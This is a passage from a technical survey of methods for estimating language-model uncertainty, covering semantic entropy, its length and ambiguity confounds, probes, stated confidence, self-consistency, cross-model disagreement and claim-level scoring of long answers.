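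Braun and colleagues made a similar check on three reasoning models and four benchmarks. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.686, slightly above the 0.678 of semantic entropy, which required ten sampled answers. Among outputs of similar length, the AUROC of length fell to 0.524, while that of semantic entropy fell by only 0.018. Without this control, the two would have looked about equally informative. Length can also bias the automatic labels used in such tests, as a later section explains.

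### Several valid answers

Questions with more than one right answer remain a problem even after correcting for wording and length. Suppose a model asked for a short poem about the sea could write any of twenty good poems with equal probability. Each poem has a probability of 0.05, and the entropy is 3.0 nats. A model that guesses uniformly among twenty capital cities has the same entropy, but 19 of its 20 possible answers are wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* gives the general rule that each of $N$ equally likely valid answers has a probability of $1/N$ and an uncertainty of $\ln N$, even if the model knows them all. Requests for an opinion have the same problem, because two defensible opinions can contradict each other.

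Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, contrast the question about the capital of France with "What is a date?", where "date" could mean a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. Replies about any of the three are adequate, though their meanings differ. They propose asking a judge, such as another language model, whether each sampled reply is adequate, and using the share of adequate replies as the confidence score. If four of ten replies describe the fruit, four describe the day and two are nonsense, the entropy over meanings is high, at 1.05 nats, but the share of adequate replies is 0.8. This score predicted errors better than semantic entropy for OPT, a family of older open models, but it depends on a judge that can recognise a good answer.

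*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has. The model can defensibly answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A trained error predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. A version that also estimated whether the question was ambiguous put the chance near zero. A later section covers how a system can detect ambiguity and use it to choose a measure.

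Models can give consistent answers even when a question is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* also tested questions that couldn't be answered without clarification because the researchers had removed essential context. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and often kept to it across samples, so their uncertainty was lower than for questions they had answered wrongly. Uncertainty can therefore be too low when context is missing, as well as too high when a question has several valid answers.

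### Answers that imply one another

Grouping answers by meaning still treats the groups as mutually exclusive, but some answers are more specific versions of others. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of "in the 1920s", which implies "in the early 20th century". The second phrase could also refer to 1905, so the two are not equivalent and semantic entropy puts them in separate groups. Suppose a model answers "1926" with a probability of 0.4, "in the 1920s" with 0.35 and "in the early 20th century" with 0.25. The entropy of the three groups is 1.08 nats, even though all three answers can be true together.

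Their method uses one-way entailment, where one answer implies another but not the reverse. It adds the probability of each general answer to the most specific answers that imply it, then calculates the entropy of those specific answers. Here all the probability goes to "1926", so the uncertainty is zero. If the model also proposed 1929, the probability of "in the 1920s" would count towards both years, and the method would raise the final score because the years contradict each other. Across four question-answering datasets and eight models, the method ranked first on average. Its largest gain in AUROC over semantic entropy was 7.1%, on questions whose answers implied one another.

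The repair can understate uncertainty. If a model generated "in the 1920s" nine times and "1926" once, the method would also report zero uncertainty, although the answers give little evidence that the model could identify the year. This is harmless if the question asks for the decade, but a mistake if it asks for the year.

### Why spread works with one right answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why spread is a useful signal on ordinary test questions and why it stops being one when several answers are valid. They assume that each question has a true distribution over answers, $p^*$, and compare it with the model's distribution, $p$:

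$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y) \;=\; H(p^*) \;+\; \sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the spread of the true answers. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth, which Tomov and colleagues define as epistemic uncertainty.

If only one answer, $y^*$, is right, $p^*$ gives it a probability of 1, so the aleatoric term is zero and the gap is $-\ln p(y^*)$. High spread then guarantees a large gap. For example, a model that spreads its probability equally over three answers can give the right one at most a third, so the gap is at least $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

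Low spread gives a weaker guarantee. A model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to one answer has a gap of 0.05 if that answer is right and at least 3.0 if it is wrong. Entropy is the same in both cases, but training makes the second case rare. If the average gap over all questions is 0.3, no more than 10% of questions can have a gap of 3.0 or more. Low spread usually goes with a right answer because the model is good on average, so this would not hold for a model that was often confidently wrong.

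Both steps fail when $p^*$ is itself spread out. One question in their data asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. The estimated true distribution is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matches it exactly has an entropy of 1.1 nats and no gap. A model that gives heat 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each is further from the truth, with a gap of 1.91, even though its entropy is only 0.11 nats.

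The problem affects every score calculated from $p$ alone, because any distribution a model produces matches one possible truth perfectly and is far from another. Comparing several models doesn't solve this. If three models are each certain of a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average is exactly right when the three answers are equally likely.

### How far performance falls

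To test the argument, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known true distributions $p^*$. They took questions with several answers from two existing collections and reworded them to ask for just one. They estimated $p^*$ by counting how often each answer appeared with the question's main keyword in passages of the English Wikipedia, and used an entailment model to check that the passages stated the fact. This produced MAQA\*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA\*, with 2,553.

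The table shows how often, for pairs of questions, each estimator gave the higher uncertainty to the question with the larger gap. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA is a standard question set, and the study treats each of its questions as having one answer. All rows use Gemma 3 12B, and the third combines it with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
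| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Highest sequence probability | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Small network reading the model's internal states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Tomov and colleagues call this near-random performance, a description that fits MAQA\* better than AmbigQA\*. The higher figures on AmbigQA\* are largely due to questions on which one answer dominates. The contrast with TriviaQA grew with model size. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Small models often don't know any valid answer and guess, so varied answers still indicate ignorance. Larger models come closer to the true distribution of answers, so more of the variation comes from the question itself.

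The results changed little when the researchers counted facts in two other text collections. But Wikipedia counts may not be the right standard, because no one has shown that an ideal model would name heat, fuel and oxygen in the proportions in which Wikipedia mentions them. The model that nearly always says "heat" has a large gap under this definition, yet its answer is correct every time. The study shows that spread can't measure distance from a distribution of true answers, which is different from whether a particular answer is correct.

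The fall is smaller when the target is correctness. On the matched questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, the prediction-rejection ratios of sequence probability and semantic entropy each dropped by about 0.16, from just under 0.6. Some estimators did slightly better on questions with several answers, including 4 of the 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 7 of the 16 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that uncertainty predicted errors better on unambiguous questions but still had some value on ambiguous ones.

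The results were even milder on *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), the original dataset behind MAQA\*. It has 2,042 questions with several answers each, covering world knowledge, mathematics and common sense. On world knowledge, the average AUROC of token entropy was 0.75 for single-answer questions and 0.68 for those with several answers. Agreement between five sampled responses fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

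The form of the question explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues asked for all the answers at once, such as every judge in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. A model with this knowledge should list all three judges every time, so the complete list works like a single right answer, and varying lists suggest missing knowledge. Tomov and colleagues asked for only one item from the list, so even a well-informed model can correctly give different answers. Asking for the complete list makes agreement informative again, but this is impossible for open-ended requests such as a good poem about the sea.

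### When an output is neither right nor wrong

All these tests use short answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Yang and colleagues left out long answers partly because the correctness of a long answer can be vague. A calibrated confidence of 0.7 in a biography or summary has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as a correct one.

Suppose a model writes ten biographies. Three have 90% of their claims supported, four have 60%, and three have 30%. If a biography counts as correct when at least half its claims are supported, seven of the ten are correct, and a confidence of 0.7 in each is perfectly calibrated. If the threshold is 80% instead, only three of the same biographies are correct, and the same confidence is 40 points too high.

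Predicting a graded score avoids the cut-off, but the result still depends on which measure of quality is used. In the translation tests by Vashurin and colleagues, removing the length trend from summed log-probability improved the prediction-rejection ratio by 0.09 under two automatic measures of translation quality and by 0.18 under a third. When a text is judged on several qualities, its overall score also depends on the weight given to each. If one summary scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for relevance, and another scores 0.6 for both, the first has the higher average with equal weights (0.65 against 0.60). If relevance counts twice as much, the second does (0.60 against 0.57). Token probabilities don't contain these weights, which depend on what the reader needs the summary for.

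## How can a short answer be scored by its meaning?

Semantic entropy accounts for varied wording by grouping sampled answers that share a meaning, then measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised it and tested it on more models.

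### Semantic entropy step by step

1. A program asks the model the same question $N$ times with sampling on, usually ten times.
2. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing group.
3. In each comparison, an entailment model reads the question with both answers and decides whether the first answer implies the second and whether the second implies the first. If both hold, the new answer joins the group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
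4. Each group $C_i$ gets a probability. The program either adds up the sequence probabilities of its answers and divides by the total for all groups, or uses the group's share of the $N$ answers.
5. The program takes the entropy of the $K$ groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

In the earlier example about the capital of France, the three wordings of "Paris" imply one another when read with the question, and "Lyon" implies none of them. The "Paris" answers therefore form one group with probability 0.9, and "Lyon" forms another with probability 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

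The entailment model must be given the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and checked its decisions by hand on 300 generated answers. The decisions were correct about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on the other. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group usually takes far fewer tests.

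Answers that differ only in detail end up in separate groups, as with "1926" and "in the 1920s" earlier. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a correct answer looked doubtful because "1998" and "1 October 1998" were grouped separately.

Counting answers in step 4 needs only the model's text, so it works with closed models. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as adding probabilities. Both versions measure the model's uncertainty about the question, not its confidence in one answer.

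### Early results

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from 2022. With the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a given passage. On the trivia questions, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The number of meanings alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79.

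The 2024 study tested six models on five question sets, including biomedical questions and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over the separate strings and 0.687 for a classifier that used the model's internal state and was trained on labelled answers.

Results on newer models are somewhat lower. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, measured AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.77 for semantic entropy on Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, using one Chinese and one English question set.

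### Meanings that a small sample misses

As with fixed labels, a small sample can miss the rarer answers, which makes the estimated entropy too low. In the Paris example, estimates from counting ten answers average about 0.27 nats, below the true 0.33.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $n$ answers contain $k$ meanings, and $f_1$ of those meanings appear only once, the estimated total number of meanings is:

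$$\widehat{|S|} = \frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

Meanings that appear only once suggest that others remain unseen. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The sample contains four meanings ($k = 4$), two of which appear only once ($f_1 = 2$), and the estimated total is five. Adjusting the entropy for unseen meanings raises it from 1.09 to 1.42 nats.

The formula fails when every answer has a different meaning, because the denominator is then zero. For this case, McCabe and colleagues use a count that an earlier study derived from a graph. Each answer is a point in the graph, and the strength of the link between two points is the average probability that one answer implies the other. The number of meanings calculated from the whole graph can be fractional, so two closely related answers can count as fewer than two meanings. The final estimate is the larger of the two counts when both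 exist.

To test the correction, the researchers treated the semantic entropy of 100 samples as the true value and tried to estimate it from ten. The corrected estimate had the smallest squared error for all five models on all four datasets. On biomedical questions, the correction reduced the error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. At detecting wrong answers, however, the two estimated counts of meanings ranked above every version of entropy, including the corrected one. The correction also assumes that the grouping is right. If the entailment model splits equivalent answers, it creates false single-answer groups, and the formula then adds more meanings to a count that is already too high.

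### Degrees of similarity

Longer answers cause a different problem. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that the number of groups rose with the length of the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B on one question set. When all ten answers to a question fall into separate groups, counting gives an entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, whether the answers are near-paraphrases or unrelated.

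Their method drops the groups and uses the similarity $f(a_i, a_j)$ between each pair of answers:

$$\mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The inner sum is large when answer $a_i$ has close neighbours, and a smaller $\tau$ gives the closest ones more influence. In one example, semantic entropy would put three answers in three groups, $\tau = 1$, and each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. If every pair of different answers has a similarity of 0.9, the score is −2.03. If every pair has a similarity of 0.1, the score rises to −1.60, which means more uncertainty. Semantic entropy would be 1.10 in both cases. A variant weights each answer by its length-normalised sequence probability.

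Kernel language entropy, a 2024 method, also uses graded links. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the strength of a link is the number of directions in which entailment holds. "1998" and "1 October 1998" would therefore have a link of half strength instead of none. The method gives the same result as semantic entropy if links exist only within groups.

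Studies disagree about which graded method is better. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method beat both semantic entropy and kernel language entropy on question answering, summarization and translation. McCabe and colleagues compared methods only on question answering and found that kernel language entropy tied for first, while Nguyen's method came sixth.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) also groups answers by meaning, but without an entailment model. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose embeddings are close. The paper reports a limited loss of accuracy and groups that are easier to inspect.

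### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, do this repeated sampling only during training. They sample ten answers to each training question, calculate the semantic entropy and mark it as high or low. They then train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the mark from the model's internal state during a single answer. Training the probe requires questions but no correct answers.

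The probes separated high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 in the models' later layers. They worked almost as well on the internal state just before the answer began, so a system could decline a question without generating anything. The researchers also gave Llama-2-7B passages that made the answers easy to find. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, even though it was trained without passages.

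The study also trained probes on labels that marked each answer right or wrong. On questions like those in training, the two kinds of probe predicted errors about equally well. On new question sets, the semantic entropy probes had AUROCs 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. They still did worse than sampling ten answers, and they require access to the model's internals.

### Asking the model about its answer

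P(True), a method from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" as the next token. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version whose prompt also listed the other sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples with ground-truth labels. Even with these labels, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, but it improved with model size, and the largest model tested was Llama 2 70B.

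A simpler version scores only the final answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "True" and " TRUE" and compares the total with a score based on the answer's average log-probability. On multiple-choice science questions, the calibration error of the small model Phi-2 fell from 13% to 6%. For a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, it fell only from 38% to 34%.

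The other option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which requires only the model's text output. Models often give the same few high numbers, so many answers tie. Token probabilities, if available, can provide a finer score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stops the reply after "0." and reads the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. If the digits 9, 8 and 5 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the confidence is their weighted average, 0.84.

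Stated confidence performs very differently across tests. In *Why Don't You Know?*, it was the second-best of 16 estimators on questions with one right answer, but it was useless in the tests on medical-device reports. The same paper on reasoning models found that training can improve stated confidence. Its training method lowered the Brier score of digit-based confidence from 0.312 to 0.228 on new kinds of questions.

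### Agreement with the most common answer

Self-consistency samples several answers, takes the most common one as final, and uses its share of the samples as the confidence. Simple rules can match answers that are numbers or names, but sentences have to be grouped by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

Like top-label probability and unlike entropy, the share ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. But it refers to one particular answer, which suits a system that has to keep or reject that answer. Both the share and entropy can also serve as a reward in training, as a later section explains.

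*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency with stated confidence and P(True), using GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions. Self-consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But rejecting answers by stated confidence left an average error rate of 0.30, compared with 0.44 for self-consistency. With only 50 questions, none of these differences is reliable. On competition mathematics, where the model was nearly always wrong, all three scores were weak. The program could extract a stated confidence from only 3 of 50 replies, and the average stated confidence was 0.92.

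### Combining probability and consistency

Spread across samples and the model's own confidence seem to carry different information. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them for Qwen2.5-14B in 16 combinations of classification task and prompt. Stated confidence rose with token probability in 15 of them. It was less strongly related to entropy, and often rose with entropy instead of falling.

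*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) builds a hybrid score from the model's internal certainty about a factual statement and the consistency of its reasoning across samples. It combines the two harmonically, which gives the lower value more weight. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.60. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, the hybrid had a calibration error of 12.9%, compared with 23.5% for stated confidence. This difference in calibration doesn't show whether the hybrid ranks answers better.

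The table compares what each measure requires.

| Measure | Access to the model | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from probabilities | Text and token probabilities | About ten samples and the entailment tests |
| Semantic entropy from counts | Text | About ten samples and the entailment tests |
| Semantic entropy probe | Internal states | Almost none, after training |
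| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query, plus samples if the prompt lists them |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one short query |
| Self-consistency | Text | About ten samples and a way to match answers |
| Hybrid | Usually token probabilities | Several samples |

The methods can't be ranked as clearly by accuracy. Semantic entropy beat P(True) by 9 points of AUROC in the largest of these tests, but the models tested are now old. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that comparisons of stated confidence with other signals disagree. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The 2026 paper's own experiments show that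 which signal does best can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical.

### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" every time, the answers form one group and the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers of "Canberra". Self-consistency gives both a confidence of 1. The corrections for small samples don't help, because a single group of ten answers is no evidence of unseen meanings. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would also fail to distinguish the two cases.

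Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Their example is a model that names the correct target of a cancer drug in some samples and a similar but wrong one in others. They excluded misconceptions learned from the training data, which their method cannot detect.

The share of consistent answers that are wrong varies greatly. In Arana and colleagues' study of answer instability, 9.5% of unanimous answers were wrong. Ma and colleagues looked at questions for which all sampled answers had the same meaning. On the English trivia questions, about 14% of these answers were wrong for ERNIE and 25% for Qwen3-8B. On the Chinese questions, the figures were 23% and 44%.

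AUROC can be good despite these errors. For example, a model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, with its sampled answers unanimous on all 70. Of the 30 it gets wrong, its samples vary on 20 and are unanimous on 10. Semantic entropy is higher for the 20 varying errors than for any right answer, but the other 10 errors tie with the right answers, so the AUROC is 0.83. A system that keeps only unanimous answers keeps 80, of which 10 are wrong, and no stricter threshold can remove those 10.

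### The clustering objection

The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da et al., 2026) extends this criticism to most of the field. Clustering algorithms group data by similarity without labels, so they can measure how well the groups separate but not whether a group corresponds to anything true. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, and graph-based measures do so implicitly by estimating the number of groups in the graph. The paper argues that P(True) is also a form of clustering, because it tests whether an answer lies in a region of the model's internal states associated with high belief. In a plot of these states for Qwen2.5-32B, answers with high and low P(True) formed separate clusters.

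Results also depend on settings such as the temperature, the number of samples and the threshold for entailment, and the method provides no way to tell which settings are right. Because there is no ground truth for how uncertain a model should be, researchers test the scores against correctness, which is itself hard to judge for open-ended answers. Chen, Da and colleagues argue that the measures lack a common target. They listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each measure. For semantic entropy and P(True), the questions on both lists were only 8% of those on either list, compared with about 5% for two random lists.

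The paper also answers several defences of these scores. Some argue that uncertainty describes what a model believes, so a confident score for a confident error is accurate and the model is at fault. The paper accepts this for research on models, but argues that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is also how researchers already test these scores. Others argue that high AUROCs show consistency is good enough. The paper replies that easy cases dominate the average, while the most dangerous errors are those a model repeats consistently. It adds that larger models are unlikely to solve the problem, because post-training can damage calibration and a more capable model can produce more coherent errors. A final objection is that open-ended text has no single truth, but the paper responds that a drug dose or a legal citation in such text is still right or wrong.

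The central argument is conclusive for any score that depends only on agreement among one model's samples, because ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones. Such scores can still be useful, because high agreement usually goes with a right answer when the model is good on average, as an earlier section explained. An AUROC near 0.8 reflects this.

The case against P(True) is weaker. The model calculates P(True) from its internal states, so those states would probably differ between high and low scores whether or not the score tracked the truth. A model can also give the same answer every time and still assign a low probability to "True" when asked whether that answer is true. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token probabilities could also, in principle, expose an answer that the model always gives but whose tokens have low probability.

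Chen, Da and colleagues say the criticism about clustering does not apply to token-level entropy, disagreement among separately trained models, or classifiers trained on labelled answers. They favour training and testing against external truth. Labels can expose consistent errors, but only if the labelled examples resemble later questions. The label-trained classifier in the 2024 study did worse than semantic entropy even on familiar data, and even worse on unfamiliar data.

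### Using the strength of the logits

Ma and colleagues had proposed a partial solution a year earlier. Their method, Semantic Energy, also groups answers by meaning, but it scores a group by the model's logits instead of its probabilities. Turning logits into probabilities discards their overall level. Two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 4 and 2. The method assumes that higher logits indicate a subject the model has learned well. For a group $C$ from $n$ sampled answers, with $T_s$ tokens in answer $s$ and a logit of $z(s_t)$ for the token at position $t$, the uncertainty is:

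$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in C}\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} -z(s_t)$$

Semantic Energy can therefore give different scores to two questions with unanimous answers. On such questions, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. Semantic Energy had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.67 on them, across two models and two datasets. On all questions, it scored 3 to 6 points higher than semantic entropy.

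The position paper lists Semantic Energy among the clustering methods, but only its first step is clustering. Its score also uses information beyond the grouping, so the argument about identical patterns of agreement doesn't apply. The score still separates errors from right answers only weakly. At an AUROC of 0.6, many confident errors get safer scores than right answers. Semantic entropy was also the only established measure in the comparison, so part of the gain might come from ordinary token probabilities. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't tie the logits to a fixed scale. Adding the same number to every logit changes the score but not the model's probabilities.

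### Comparing answers with other models

A model that always answers "Sydney" agrees with itself, but other models may answer "Canberra". Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score. With $s$ for the similarity in meaning of two answers, they calculate:

$$\mathrm{AU} = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ within the model} \qquad \mathrm{TU} = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ across models} \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \mathrm{TU} - \mathrm{AU}$$

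AU measures the spread of the model's own answers, and TU is the total uncertainty. EU is the disagreement with other models that the model's own spread doesn't explain. If a model's answers are identical but their average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, AU is 0 and both EU and TU are 0.7.

The main experiment used five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks. The total score used two answers from each model and the baseline used ten answers from one model, so both had ten samples. The total score had a higher average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on questions that require several facts, 0.14 on questions about a passage and 0.13 on translation. Among the 5% of answers with the least spread, where semantic entropy can't separate right from wrong answers, the wrong ones had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty.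 On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The accuracy of the accepted answers improved less. On the questions that require several facts, keeping the 80% of answers with the lowest scores gave 69.2% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the baseline. EU alone was often worse than AU alone, because models also disagree when a question has several good answers.

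This answers the clustering objection better than Semantic Energy does. It is also more practical than the groups of models that Chen, Da and colleagues dismissed, because they had in mind training several copies of one model, whereas Hamidieh and colleagues use models that already exist. But the score still measures agreement, now among several models, and it fails if they all repeat the same error. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the total score reduced the average error rate over all thresholds, but accuracy with 80% of answers kept fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. The researchers attribute the limited gain there to the variety of valid answers. Misconceptions that the models share could have the same effect, and a later section examines how often models make the same mistakes.

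## How can a long answer be scored claim by claim?

Self-consistency and semantic entropy produce one score per answer or question. This suits answers that are right or wrong as a whole, but a long answer usually mixes right and wrong statements. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked five models for short biographies, which contained 22 to 24 claims on average. Depending on the model, Wikipedia did not support 21% to 35% of those claims. A single score for the whole biography can't show a reader which claims to check.

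One score can also hide differences between texts. Suppose a model writes a biography with four claims, and a program then samples five more biographies of the same person. If 5, 5, 4 and 1 of the samples support the four claims, the claims score 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the average is 0.75. A biography with support counts of 4, 4, 4 and 3 has the same average, but only the first biography has a claim that stands out as the one to check.

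Comparing whole texts doesn't solve this. Grouping long answers by meaning tends to put each answer in its own group (see the previous section). Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, found that long answers to the same question nearly all get high similarity scores, which hides disagreements about details. In their example, sampled texts about the pharaoh Ramesses IV agree on his place in the 20th Dynasty but give different dates for his reign.

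Bouchard and colleagues describe the alternative as three stages: split the text into pieces, score each piece, and combine the scores.

### Splitting the text

Ordinary software can split a long answer into sentences, but splitting it into claims usually requires a language model. Bouchard and colleagues prompted the model to write one fact per claim, with names instead of pronouns. In one example from their prompt, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes eight claims. Three of these are that he was a Command Module Pilot, that he was one on Apollo 11, and that he was one on Apollo 11 in 1969. If he had never been a Command Module Pilot, that one mistake would count three times, while a wrong birth date would count once.

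Sentences contained about five claims on average, and a sentence counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong. In the biographies, 35% to 53% of sentences were fully supported, compared with 65% to 79% of claims. Rejecting whole sentences therefore discards many correct claims.

The splitting seems accurate. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misrepresented the text and 13 that were unclear without context. They also found three claims that the model had missed. Repeatability is a bigger problem. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used another tool to extract claims from the same responses twice, and fewer than half of the responses produced identical lists. A text's score can therefore change between runs. Two annotators also agreed that 24 of 300 extracted items were not claims.

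### Comparing a piece with other samples

LUQ, the method of Zhang and colleagues, checks each sentence of an answer against other answers to the same prompt.

1. A program samples several answers to the prompt and splits each one into sentences.
2. For each sentence $s$ and each other answer $r'$, an entailment model produces two raw scores, $l_e$ for entailment and $l_c$ for contradiction. The program converts them into a probability that $r'$ supports $s$:

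$$P(\text{entail} \mid s, r') = \frac{\exp(l_e)}{\exp(l_e) + \exp(l_c)}$$

3. The average over all the sentences in an answer and all the other answers is the confidence in that answer.
4. One minus this confidence, averaged over all the answers, is the uncertainty for the prompt.

A variant called LUQ-Atomic uses claims instead of sentences. With $m$ other samples $y_1$ to $y_m$, the confidence in a single claim $c$ is:

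$$C(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(\text{entail} \mid c, y_j)$$

In tests on 500 biographies with six models, LUQ's uncertainty correlated negatively with the share of supported claims, ranging from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models are now old, but later methods still build on LUQ's formula.

Entailment models have a third label, neutral, for texts that neither support nor contradict a claim, and LUQ's formula leaves it out. Suppose a sample never mentions a claim, and the model gives probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.97 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. LUQ's formula gives a support of 0.67, while the plain entailment probability is 0.02. Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment ranked claims better for every model and dataset they tested. With plain entailment, samples that don't mention a claim lower its score. This works if invented details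 rarely recur, but it also lowers the score of a true detail that most samples happen to leave out.

Entailment models can struggle when one of the texts is long. LUQ-Pair therefore compares a sentence with each sentence of the other answer and keeps the highest probability:

$$C(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{s' \in y_j} P(\text{entail} \mid s, s')$$

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of pieces each response is split into. Checking a five-sentence answer against ten samples takes about 250 comparisons, but checking an answer with 25 claims would take about 6,250, which Bouchard and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to test.

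### Questions and graphs

Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to long texts by turning each claim into a question. For a claim such as "She was born in Lyon", a language model writes a question that the claim would answer, such as "Where was she born?". The original model then answers the question several times, and the agreement among its answers is the claim's score.

Graph methods return to the sampled texts but also use the connections between claims. A program extracts the claims from every sample, merges duplicates, and draws a link between a claim and a sample whenever the sample supports the claim. The number of links a claim has, divided by the number of samples, is the simple support score. Closeness centrality, one of the more elaborate scores, measures how near a claim is to everything else in the graph. With $m$ samples, $N$ claims, and $d(c, v)$ for the number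 of links on the shortest path from claim $c$ to another point $v$, it is:

$$\text{closeness}(c) = \frac{m + 2(N-1)}{\sum_{v \neq c} d(c, v)}$$

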